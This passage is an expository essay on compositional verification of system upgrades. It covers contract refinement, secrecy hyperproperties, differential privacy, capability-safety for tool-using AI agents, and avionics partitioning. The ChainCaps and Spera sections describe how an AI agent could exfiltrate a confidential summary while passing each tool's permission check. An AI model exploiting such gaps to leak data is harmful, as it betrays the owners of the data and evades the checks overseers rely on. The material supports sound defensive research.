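By induction on the number of upgrades, conditions 1 and 3 ensure that every installed module meets its contract, so Mᵢ ⊆ Gᵢ for every module. By condition 4, the system's set of traces is M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ. This set is contained in G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ, which is contained in P by condition 2.

The four conditions state the first four premises of the upgrade argument mathematically. The sixth premise, that the checker and the contracts stay trustworthy, matters because condition 3 must hold for every upgrade. The fifth premise, adequacy, is again not used.

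Separate teams or AI systems can improve different modules at the same time without consulting one another, and can install the results as they finish. Researchers call this practical benefit independent implementability.

P can be a safety property, a liveness property or a mixture of the two, but it has to be a set of traces. Secrecy is not a set of traces, so a refined module can leak a secret that the old one kept. If modules rely on each other's guarantees, establishing condition 2 also requires the step-by-step induction used in circular reasoning.

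Developers may also change a contract, as long as the new one refines the old one. Replacing Gᵢ with a smaller set G′ᵢ cannot enlarge the intersection in condition 2, so the condition still holds. Incer and colleagues state the more general result that composition preserves refinement, which means that refining one module's contract also refines the contract of the whole system.

One loophole in these definitions is that a module with no traces meets every contract, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, show how an ordinary-looking refinement can lead to such a module. Their system receives a number x of at least 2 and must output 4x, using two modules that each double their input. The first module's contract assumes x ≥ 0 and guarantees an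 output of 2x. A supplier changes the assumption to x ≥ −5 and the guarantee to "the output is 2x, and x is less than 1". The new contract is formally a refinement. But the module doesn't control x, which is never less than 2 in this system, so no module that meets the new contract can run there.

To close the loophole, they require contracts to be receptive, which means that for every input the assumption allows, the guarantee allows some output. They prove that this is enough if the modules form a one-way chain, but it can fail if the modules form a loop. If one module must set b = y + 1 and the other must set y = b + 1, each can produce an output for any input, but together they would need y = y + 2. The one-step delay used in circular reasoning would remove this conflict, and b and y would keep growing.

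### Upgrading the purchasing assistant

Suppose the assistant's current estimator is always 4 percent too low. A new one is exactly right on nine items in ten, but on the tenth the real price is 10 percent above the estimate. The average error falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, which would be a clear improvement by most benchmarks.

It still breaks the contract, and it can also break the spending limit. If the planner uses its whole allowance on a single item, the assistant has a one in ten chance of paying 95 × 1.10 = 104.50. On longer lists, the assistant exceeds the limit only if badly estimated items make up more than about 53 percent of the planned spending. A test on lists of many small items would probably miss the problem.

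A developer could make the new estimator acceptable by adding 5 percent to all its figures. The highest ratio of price to estimate would then be 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, which is within the contract. But the nine estimates that were exactly right would now be 5 percent too high, and the average error would be about 5 percent, worse than the old estimator's. The contract would accept this version and reject the more accurate one because it bounds the ratio of price to estimate, not the average error. The proof of the spending limit uses only that bound.

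The planner has a different problem. A new version that plans purchases with estimates of up to 98 would get more of the shopping list done, but with the present estimator it could spend 98 × 1.05 = 102.90. It would be safe with an estimator that guaranteed 2 percent. The four combinations are:

| Planner's allowance | Estimator's margin | Most the assistant can spend |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 percent | 99.75 |
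| 95 | 2 percent | 96.90 |
| 98 | 5 percent | 102.90 |
| 98 | 2 percent | 99.96 |

The developer must therefore upgrade the estimator first. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows any order only for upgrades that meet the existing contracts. The 2 percent estimator meets its existing contract, so the developer could install it at any time. The new planner doesn't meet its existing contract, because an allowance of 98 is a weaker guarantee than one of 95. Before installing the planner, the developer has to change both contracts and check again that together they imply the limit.

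The better estimator produces little benefit until this happens. With the old planner, the assistant can spend at most 96.90, and the extra precision goes unused. Many improvements probably help mainly by letting other modules do more. To benefit from them, developers have to revise the proof of the whole system, though they can keep the proofs that unchanged modules meet their unchanged contracts. The new work is one multiplication for the assistant, but it could be most of the original effort for a system with dozens of interacting contracts.

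The new contracts also rule out some old versions. If the 2 percent estimator develops a fault and an engineer restores the previous one, the system could again violate the limit. The previous estimator was safe for months, but the planner now depends on the tighter margin, so the engineer has to restore the old planner first.

The theorem covers complete traces of a fixed set of modules, so it does not apply to a run in which a module is upgraded partway through. Even if both upgrades are installed in the correct order, the planner may still have several stored estimates from the old estimator. If it applies its new allowance of 98 to those estimates, the assistant could still spend 102.90. The simplest remedy is to install upgrades only between runs. Otherwise, the contracts must also cover the changeover.

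### What current tools can compute

Doing these calculations by hand is impractical for large systems. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that checks refinement and computes compositions and quotients. Its first version handled conditions written as linear inequalities. The spending limit for three items can be written this way, with an inequality r ≤ 1.05e for each item and one capping the sum of the estimates at 95.

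Pacti expresses its results only in terms of a system's external inputs and outputs. In one example, a module that accepts inputs up to 2 feeds a module that accepts inputs up to 1, and each outputs no more than it receives. Pacti computes that the pair accepts inputs up to 1 and outputs no more than it receives, without mentioning the value passed between them. Removing such internal values keeps contracts short enough for people to read and for the program to combine again. Later applications include *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) and *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

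Bounds calculated from contracts can be pessimistic. For a small digital filter, Pacti bounded the rounding error at 0.769, but trying every possible input gave a maximum of 0.688. The contracts allow for the worst case in each component, and these worst cases may never happen together, so a contract-based check may reject a safe upgrade. Pacti also does not combine two modules in a loop if each one's assumption depends on the other's output.

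Linear inequalities can't express temporal conditions such as "always" or "eventually". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, October 2026) extended Pacti to a form of temporal logic called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1). A GR(1) contract can describe how a run starts, what must be true at every step, and what must keep recurring. It can therefore include some liveness properties as well as safety properties.

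Their main example is an emergency braking system in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 metres per second. The supervisor's contract lets it command a speed as low as a tenth of the distance to the obstacle, so at 16 metres it could command 1.6 metres per second. Composing the contracts exposed this conflict, because the combined contract requires the obstacle to be at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning, which neither original contract required. Since warnings occur only within 15 metres, the combined contract excludes all distances between 15 and 20 metres. A car that slowly approaches an obstacle will pass through that range, so a developer would have to revise one of the contracts before real use.

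Narter and colleagues also used the quotient to work out what a replacement supervisor must do. They required the vehicle's next speed, in metres per second, to be at least 1 below the distance in metres. Because the vehicle may exceed its commanded speed by up to 0.5, the supervisor's commands must be at least 1.5 below the distance. This extra margin resembles the one that the planner leaves for the estimator's error. The quotient includes other conditions, such as one on making progress when the road is clear. The existing supervisor met all the conditions, and any other supervisor that meets them can replace it. Computing the full composition and the quotient took about a second.

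The program uses conservative approximations to keep its results in GR(1) form. When it reports that one contract refines another, it is correct, but it may miss refinements that exist. None of 16,000 results in a randomised test was unsound. But among the nontrivial cases, the program found the exact answer only 35.3 percent of the time when it had to strengthen a condition and 78.6 percent when it had to weaken one.

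The program also examines a limited number of steps at a time. Suppose a budget never goes below zero but falls by at least 1 at every step. If the budget starts high enough, this can continue for any finite number of steps but not forever, so a check with a fixed window will not find the contradiction.

The running time depends heavily on how many internal variables the program must remove. In one family of problems with true-or-false variables, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six and more than ten minutes for eight. With numerical variables, removing eight took less than a second. An exact method was faster on some problems with many variables, but took over five minutes once a problem had six liveness conditions. Narter and colleagues' program took under half a second even with eight such conditions. These problems are small compared with the interface between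 two language-model agents, which may exchange pages of text.

The main limitation of these tools is that they calculate with contracts but do not check whether a module meets its contract. Incer, Badithela and colleagues list this as a missing feature of Pacti. The tools therefore help with the second premise of the upgrade argument but leave the third to another method, and the third is usually harder to establish for learned modules. In one Pacti example, the quotient determines how reliably a self-driving car's vision system must recognise pedestrians. At the shortest distance considered, the required rate is about 96 percent. The researchers propose measuring the rate on a test set, but the result would support the contract only for roads like those in the test set.

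Work on contracts for language models is at an earlier stage. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) enforce contracts on the tool calls of individual agents. They describe this as a first step towards composing and refining such contracts.

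## Properties that separate checks cannot establish

The second premise of the upgrade argument is that the contracts together imply the system-wide property. This was easy to establish for the spending limit, but for some other properties, every module can pass what looks like the right check while the system fails. Of these properties, researchers have studied secrecy the most.

### Two harmless messages that reveal a secret

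Suppose a system holds a secret bit s, which is 0 or 1. One module flips a fair coin to get a random bit r, publishes r, and passes it to a second module. The second module publishes s ⊕ r, where ⊕ (XOR, or "exclusive or") gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret s | Random bit r | First module publishes | Second module publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
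| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each module publishes 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the secret is, so someone who reads only one output learns nothing about the secret. Someone who reads both learns the secret, which is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't. A checker that tested each output separately for a statistical relationship to the secret would approve both modules.

This is a simple form of encryption, with r as the key. In a realistic version, a backup tool might upload encrypted customer files to a public server, and a new logging module might write the encryption keys to a public log. The keys are random numbers that contain no customer information, and the files are unreadable without them, so a reviewer who looked at either module alone might have no reason to object.

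The two modules don't need to run at the same time. If one version of a module publishes r, and a later version finds r in memory and publishes s ⊕ r, anyone who kept the first output can work out the secret s.

### Why refinement can leak information

The replacement theorem covers only properties that are sets of traces, and secrecy is not one. Consider a trace in which the secret is 1 and a module publishes 1. Whether this reveals anything depends on whether the module could also have published 1 if the secret had been 0, which is a fact about other traces.

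*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such cases. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty H when the set of all traces the system can produce is a member of H. Every ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty whose members are all the subsets of P.

A refined module produces only traces that its contract permits, and this can destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, choosing freely among the three. Since it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, its possible outputs are independent of the secret. If we write each trace as a pair (secret, output), its traces are:

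{(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)}

A new version that always outputs h has the traces {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. The old version could have produced both, so the new version is a valid refinement, but it reveals the secret on every run. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox.

The purchasing assistant could have the same problem. Suppose its contracts let it buy paper and pens in either order, and the old planner decides by flipping a coin. A new planner buys the paper first only when the owner's account is nearly empty. It stays within the spending limit, and the old planner could have produced any of its traces. But a shop that sees the order can now learn something about the owner's finances, and no test that examines one trace at a time will find a violation.

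Other hyperproperties can fail in the same way. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on mean response time across all of a system's runs. If a service takes 0.2 seconds on half its runs and 1.4 seconds on the other half, its mean is 0.8 seconds, which meets a limit of 1 second. A version that always takes 1.4 seconds is a refinement of that service, but it exceeds the limit.

Refinement preserves hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies one, so does every subset. Observational determinism, for example, requires any two traces that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same. A system violates it only if two of its traces start alike and then visibly differ, and removing traces cannot create such a pair.

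A checker can test for this by running two copies of a module side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and reporting an error if their public outputs differ. More generally, Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k traces are always enough to expose a violation, the hyperproperty is equivalent to a formal safety property of k copies of the system running together. Standard verification methods then apply, although each extra copy multiplies the number of states to search.

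Observational determinism rules out all publicly visible randomness, so a language model that chooses its words at random would fail even if it had no access to any secret. A developer could avoid this by treating the random choices as public inputs. In the XOR example, the module that publishes r would then pass, but the module that publishes s ⊕ r would fail because, for any given r, its output changes with the secret.

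### Connecting systems that each keep a secret

In the 1980s, computer security researchers wanted to build systems that people with different security clearances could share. A leading definition of secrecy was Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, which requires that removing all commands issued by users with access to secrets would not change what other users see. The researchers also wanted to know whether connecting two secure systems would produce a combined system that was also secure.

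In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy generalised noninterference, his extension of noninterference to systems that make random choices, while the system formed by connecting them does not. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains the counterexample and shows how much information the connected system can leak.

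In the example, two modules handle secret requests. McLean supposes that an idle module replies "nothing to cancel" half the time when a public "cancel" command arrives, and that each module works too fast for anyone to keep it busy. Each module on its own is therefore always idle when the command arrives, and the public sees the reply half the time whatever the secret users do.

Now connect the modules in a loop, so that each passes its finished requests to the other. A single secret request then circulates forever, and one of the two modules is always busy. If either is equally likely to be the busy one, the probabilities are:

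| Public sees "nothing to cancel" from | No secret request | One secret request in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| neither module | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| the first only | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| the second only | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| both | 25 percent | 0 percent |

If both replies appear, the public knows there is no secret request. McLean estimates that a malicious program inside the system could send about 0.17 bits per message this way, or one bit of secret information in about six messages, even though neither module leaks anything by itself.

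Feedback between systems causes the failure to compose. McLean shows that generalised noninterference is preserved if one system sends its output to another and receives nothing back. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and give a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

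Many secrecy conditions require that for any two traces of a system, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Refinement and composition both remove traces. This preserves formal safety properties, which only rule out certain behavior, but it can destroy secrecy by removing a trace that the condition requires.

The one-step delay that makes circular reasoning sound for formal safety properties doesn't help here, because McLean's feedback loop already has one. In McCullough's example, for every n, the two modules have runs that include a secret request and both public replies and fit together for n steps. But no such runs fit together forever, so induction over time cannot establish that the required trace exists.

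Researchers then looked for stronger conditions that do compose. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. Connecting any collection of restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. McLean proposed separability, which requires every possible secret side of a run to be compatible with every possible public side. Separability still holds when systems are connected with feedback, but it applies only to systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones. For example, a separable system could not record public events in an audit file and send that file to a user with access to secrets.

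Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) derives many of these results from a single lemma. It also presents a composable condition weaker than forward correctability, Johnson and Thayer's earlier condition. Weaker conditions are usually easier for a module to meet, but some still restrict how programmers may write the code. *Proving Concurrent Noninterference*, by Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, compares variants by weighing the security they provide against how harsh those restrictions are.

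Mantel also points out that some modules need no check. A module that handles no secrets meets all the basic conditions he considers, and so does one that produces nothing the public can see, provided in some cases that it never refuses an input. Developers then have to verify only the modules that both handle secrets and communicate with the public. In an AI agent, they could let a frequently upgraded language model read confidential files if its only connection to the outside world was through a small module that rarely changed and had been verified to meet one of the composable conditions.

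Most of these conditions concern what is possible, not how likely it is. If Clarkson and Schneider's system chooses among 0, 1 and the secret bit h with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time. The system still satisfies their secrecy policy, because both outputs remain possible for either secret. Limiting such partial leaks requires a numerical measure of leakage.

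### Guarantees that weaken as modules are added

Numerical guarantees often do compose, but they become weaker. Failure probabilities, for example, add up across modules. If a system needs all 50 of its modules to work, and each fails on a given run with probability at most 0.1 percent, the system fails with probability at most 5 percent.

This works like the spending limit, with failure probability in place of money. To keep the total below 1 percent, a developer could allow each module at most 0.02 percent. The developer can then upgrade modules any number of times without exceeding the limit, as long as each new version stays within its module's share. But adding modules requires a new allocation. If the developer replaces one module with five, each of the five must be much more reliable than the original.

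Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, treats privacy in a similar way. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a program that publishes randomised statistics about them. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that one person's data makes little difference to what anyone else sees. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5 percent. When several such programs publish results about the same people, their ε values add up. Ten programs with an ε of 0.1 have a combined ε of 1, which allows a probability to rise by a factor of about 2.7. Fifty have a combined ε of 5, which allows a factor of about 148.

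This rule doesn't apply to the XOR example because the modules share the random bit r. Each module's output has the same distribution whatever the secret s is, so each appears to have an ε of 0. But the rule requires the second program to be private for every fixed output of the first, and once r is known, s ⊕ r reveals s. A privacy contract for a module therefore has to cover its source of randomness as well as its output. For instance, it could require each module to generate fresh random numbers and keep them secret.

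Privacy losses also add up over successive versions of the same module. If 50 versions each publish new statistics about the same customers with an ε of 0.1, the total is 5, just as it would be for 50 modules running together. The induction behind the upgrade argument assumes that each upgrade leaves the system as safe as before. But each upgrade that publishes new statistics uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, so eventually the system has to stop publishing them or accept a weaker guarantee. A version that only reprocesses statistics already public adds nothing to the total.

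### Fair parts of an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems of several decision-makers, each of which is fair by itself. Their definition of fairness requires similar people to get similar treatment. If d(x, y) measures how much two people, x and y, differ in ways that matter for a decision, their chances of a favourable result may differ by at most d(x, y).

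One kind of composition arises when a person needs only one favourable decision out of several, such as admission to at least one college. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 on the relevant measure, and every college admits the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1. Each college is fair on its own, but if both students apply to five colleges that decide independently, their chances of getting at least one offer are about 67 percent and 41 percent, a gap of about 0.26. The gap for n colleges can never exceed n × 0.1, so a designer could use a budget here too by setting a stricter limit for each college.

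Budgets don't help when modules with different tasks compete. Suppose an employer and a seller of baby goods bid for the same advertising space on a web page. The employer always bids to reach two equally qualified people, one of whom has a new baby. The baby-goods seller bids more, but only for the parent, and only 80 percent of the time. Each advertiser is fair by the standard relevant to its own product, but the parent sees the job advertisement only 20 percent of the time, while the other person always sees it.

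The employer's policy treats the two people equally only if they are equally likely to be available when the employer bids. In contract terms, this is an assumption about the other advertiser that nothing in that advertiser's contract guarantees. Dwork and Ilvento describe a remedy in which the system randomly chooses which advertiser may use the space before considering who the viewer is. With a fair coin, both people would see the job advertisement half the time. This is fair, but each advertiser loses some opportunities to reach the people it values most.

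### Safe capabilities with an unsafe union

A recent theorem establishes a similar point about AI agents that use tools. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) develops a framework that Spera introduced earlier the same year. In this framework, an agent has a set of capabilities, such as reading a file or sending a message, and rules describe how capabilities combine to produce others. Each rule has the form "if all the capabilities in S are present, then the capability v is too". Spera calls this structure a hypergraph because a rule can connect several capabilities to one result, whereas an edge in an ordinary graph connects only two points.

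The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything that A makes possible. To compute it, one starts with A, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeats until nothing changes. A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

Spera's proof that safety is non-compositional uses three capabilities and one rule. Call the capabilities u₁, u₂ and f, let f be forbidden, and let the rule be "u₁ and u₂ together produce f". For example, u₁ might be the ability to read a confidential document, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the company, and f the ability to leak the document. Then:

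cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two sets are safe, but their union is not. This could not happen if every rule had only one condition, because anything reachable from the union would then be reachable from at least one of the two sets.

The proof is correct, but the mathematics is not new, as Spera largely concedes. The rules are equivalent to Horn clauses, which logicians and database researchers have used for decades. Spera calls the connection classical and says the failure affects any system with conjunctive rules. Many everyday dangers have the same structure. For example, two household cleaners can be safe separately but produce a poisonous gas when mixed.

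Spera concludes that an architecture is incomplete if it relies solely on guarantees about individual components. That conclusion holds for guarantees such as "this module cannot reach f by itself". But the upgrade argument also requires a proof that the contracts together imply the property, and in this example that proof would fail before anyone deployed the system. A developer could fix the proof by strengthening one contract, for instance to guarantee that a module with access to confidential documents never shares its output with a module that can send messages.

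The theorem also doesn't rule out checking the combination directly. This takes little computation in Spera's framework, because the time needed to compute a closure is roughly proportional to the total size of the rules. A developer who takes four modules through ten versions each, one upgrade at a time, deploys only 37 of the 10,000 possible combinations (the original and one after each of 36 upgrades), and so needs only 37 closures. A single closure might even be enough, because every subset of a safe set is safe. If the pooled capabilities of all 40 versions are safe, so is every combination.

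In this framework, adding a capability can remove safety but never restore it, so a filter that stops confidential text from leaving the company cannot count as a new capability. The developer has to represent the filter by deleting or changing rules, and the closure then provides no evidence that the filter works.

### How common joint dependencies are

To estimate how often such rules matter, Spera analysed 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks in which AI systems used multiple tools. He reports that 42.6 percent of the runs contained at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that required several capabilities at once. The rate was 47.4 percent for ToolBench and 36.5 percent for TaskBench.

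TaskBench includes its own graphs of which tools depend on which, so its labels were independent of Spera's method. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies by looking for results that needed a group of capabilities and that no chain of single-condition rules could produce. Two people then labelled a tenth of the runs by hand. Their agreement on ToolBench had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But this agreement doesn't show how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program may have systematically counted too many or too few dependencies, and he planned further tests on two other benchmarks.

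His later paper also gives a conflicting source for the figure, attributing the 42.6 percent to a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities rather than to the two benchmarks.

Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure danger, because a joint dependency can be harmless. Booking a flight, for example, requires both an itinerary and a means of payment. Spera also reports that a simple planner mishandled 38.2 percent of joint dependencies in runs where parts of the task finished at different times. Under the original definition, these were cases in which the planner started a step before all its conditions were present. The later paper presents them as safe sets with an unsafe union, but they are evidence of poor scheduling, and it is unclear whether any of them would have caused harm.

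### Two further claims about the framework

Two of Spera's other mathematical claims appear to be mistaken. The first is that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. He uses this to guarantee that a greedy method, which always adds the most useful capability next, achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible gain. But the gain is not submodular in his own three-capability example. Starting from nothing, adding either u₁ or u₂ alone enlarges the closure by 1. Adding both enlarges it by 3, because f appears as well, whereas diminishing returns would allow at most 2. The proof relies on a theorem about rank functions, but the size of a closure is not generally a rank function.

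The second claim concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. But the definition provides one. One computes the closure of the full set to confirm that it is unsafe, then computes the closure again with each capability left out in turn to confirm that the rest is safe. For a set of ten capabilities, this takes eleven closures.

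Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be so many. If a forbidden result requires 20 ingredients and each can come from either of two sources, there are at least 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a million. Spera proposes computing the list in advance so that a checker can quickly compare any new group of agents with it. This may be worthwhile for small systems, but a checker that needs to test only one combination can compute a single closure instead.

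Neither error affects the theorem about unions, and the second makes the framework look less practical than it is. A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to write down the rules, and a language model that can write and run code may combine its tools in ways nobody has listed.

Another approach tracks information as it moves through a system. *ChainCaps* describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing each tool's permission check. To prevent this, *ChainCaps* attaches to every value a list of the places it may go. When a tool combines several values, the result may go only to places on all of their lists. The summary therefore inherits the document's restrictions, so the agent cannot send it to the outside address.

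In the XOR example, s ⊕ r would inherit the restrictions on s, so the second module could not publish it. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks a message that would be harmless if r stayed private. The rule offers no protection when the individual values are unrestricted, because their combination would be unrestricted too. For example, a patient's postcode and date of birth might each be harmless to publish, but together they could identify the patient.

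## Interactions that the interface does not describe

The fourth premise of the upgrade argument is that modules affect one another only in ways their contracts describe. A contract restricts only what it mentions. Suppose the purchasing assistant's planner and estimator run on the same computer and neither contract mentions memory. A new estimator that uses up all the memory still meets its contract, but the planner may crash halfway through an order.

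*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) attributes most safety failures in systems built from components to interactions that nobody anticipated. Some occur through a pathway the designers did not know about, as when one module exhausts another's memory. Others occur when a known pathway is used in an unexpected way. For example, an estimator might return a price of zero for an item it cannot find, and the planner might treat the item as free.

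Even a safety device can create a new way for a system to fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Partitioning

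On older aircraft, each major function had its own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not stop that system from calculating or communicating. Newer aircraft use integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share processors and networks. A faulty program might then overwrite another program's memory, monopolise the processor, or block all other messages by transmitting constantly.

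Partitioning aims to protect programs that share a computer from one another as well as if each had its own. On a processor, a minimal operating system called a separation kernel keeps the programs apart. On a network, extra devices limit how often or at what times each component can transmit. Designers specify which program runs in which partition and which partitions may communicate. The configuration for one aircraft takes up many megabytes.

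Rushby gives two reasons to partition even formally verified software: other programs on the same computer may be faulty, and random hardware faults can disrupt a correct program. Partitioning also ensures what he calls "preservation of prior properties" when developers add a component. This is close to what the fourth premise requires, at least for unintended pathways.

Partitioning does not make the intended pathways safe. It can ensure that secret files reach an unclassified network only through a program meant to remove the secrets, but not that the program removes all of them.

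Partitioning also depends on the hardware. Programs running at the same time on a multi-core processor compete for shared resources. According to Aviation Today's *Interference Poses Biggest Challenge to Using Multicore Processors in Avionics*, this creates "interference channels" and delays that did not exist on the single-core processors that engineers originally designed avionics for. A program could therefore start to miss deadlines after moving to a faster chip, even if its code is unchanged. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance on such processors in *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

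### What the aviation regulator approves

Rushby wrote in 2011 that the FAA certified only airplanes and engines, not components, because it had to consider how components might interact in a specific aircraft. As of June 2026, the online federal regulations (eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*) defined a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. But they also allowed the FAA to approve "articles", which include parts and components, separately from any product.

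A manufacturer can get an article approved by meeting a technical standard order, which sets a minimum performance standard for that kind of article. The manufacturer can then make minor design changes without further approval, but a change extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation needs a new authorisation.

The FAA's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* states that such an authorisation does not by itself ensure that a computing platform is technically adequate for the aircraft system it will join. Whoever integrates the platform remains responsible for showing that it is. The FAA's concerns include faults that disable several functions at once, design errors shared by identical modules, and programs that pass separate checks but do not work together as intended.

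The draft also describes when separate checks can count towards approval of the whole. It uses an industry guideline's concept of "composability", which means that integrating a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. On a platform with this property, developers may not need to reverify every application on the fully integrated system. Earlier FAA guidance provided for acceptance letters for individual components and for their reuse. Aviation regulators thus accept a version of the modular argument, but they require evidence that the platform isolates its applications. A type certificate still covers the whole aircraft, engine or propeller.

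### Four hidden assumptions in a pair of controllers

Partitioning cannot stop a module from sending a wrong value through a permitted channel. One remedy is a mechanism that shuts the module down when it malfunctions, since other parts of a system can often tolerate missing data better than wrong data. Rushby uses a common mechanism of this kind, the self-checking pair, to show how designers can discover assumptions they have overlooked.

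A distributor sends copies of a sensor reading to two identical controllers. Each controller calculates a command, such as a valve setting. A comparator passes the command on if the two results agree and raises a fault flag if they differ. If a random fault makes one controller produce a wrong result, the pair should shut down instead of issuing a wrong command.

To find out when this works, Rushby modelled the system so that the distributor and both controllers could fail but, for simplicity, the comparator could not. He then added an imaginary ideal controller that always gets the correct reading and never fails. Whenever the fault flag is down, the pair's command must equal the ideal controller's.

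A model checker searched for violations. Each time it found one, Rushby added an assumption that ruled it out and repeated the search. There were four:

1. Both controllers fail and produce the same wrong command.

2. The distributor sends a wrong reading to one controller. The other gets the correct reading but fails, and the two commands match.

3. The distributor sends different wrong readings to the controllers. Both controllers work correctly but calculate the same command.

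4. The distributor sends the same wrong reading to both controllers.

The model checker then proved that the pair works if none of these things happens. This method can start from a rough design, but a person has to choose the assumptions. Algorithms that learn assumptions automatically need a finished, finite-state module.

The least obvious danger is that the controllers receive different wrong readings but produce the same command. Suppose each controller doubles its reading and caps the result at 20. If the correct reading is 5, the command should be 10. But if the distributor sends 12 to one controller and 15 to the other, both calculate 20, and the comparator raises no flag. The distributor may be just a solder joint connecting two wires. Added resistance can reduce the voltage at the joint, so that one controller reads a bit as 1 and the other as 0.

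A conventional model might have missed this, because engineers often replace the control law with a simple formula such as f(x) = x + 1, which always produces different commands for different readings. Rushby left the formula unspecified, so the model checker covered every possible function, including those that produce the same command for different readings.

A small redesign removes the danger by having each controller send the comparator its reading as well as its command. If the readings are 12 and 15, the comparator raises the flag, even though both commands are 20. The redesign also helps when one reading is wrong and one controller fails, but it is not a complete remedy, because a faulty controller could misreport its reading.

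Engineers may accept dangers that require two simultaneous faults because they are so improbable. But a single fault can make a distributor send the same wrong reading to both controllers, and comparing the readings does not reveal it. Rushby considers this unlikely as a random fault but warns that it could result from a systematic one, so anyone who uses the pair needs to examine this possibility further.

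Separate proofs about the controllers and the comparator would have missed both problems with the distributor. A proof about a controller would show that it calculates the right command for whatever reading it receives, and a proof about the comparator would show that it raises the flag when commands differ. Both proofs would be correct. With readings of 12 and 15, all three modules do what they should, and the fault is in a wire that the designers might not have counted as a module.

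An upgrade could also introduce the problem. If the original control law gives a different command for every reading, mismatched readings always raise the flag, even without the redesign. Suppose a developer then adds the cap of 20 to both controllers to protect the valve. The new controllers may calculate their commands correctly, but the pair no longer detects every mismatch. Checking the controllers against their contract would catch this only if the contract required different readings to produce different commands.

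### The loss of Ariane 5

Duplicating a component gives little protection against a design error that both copies share. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how such an error destroyed the rocket on its first flight, on 4 June 1996.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the system before launch but continued to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let ground crews restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this feature, but its developers kept the software the same on both rockets.

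The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers had found seven variables for which such operations could cause an error. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large to convert.

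The specification required the unit to shut down after any error of this kind. Shutting down would have suited a random hardware fault, because the backup could have taken over, but the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

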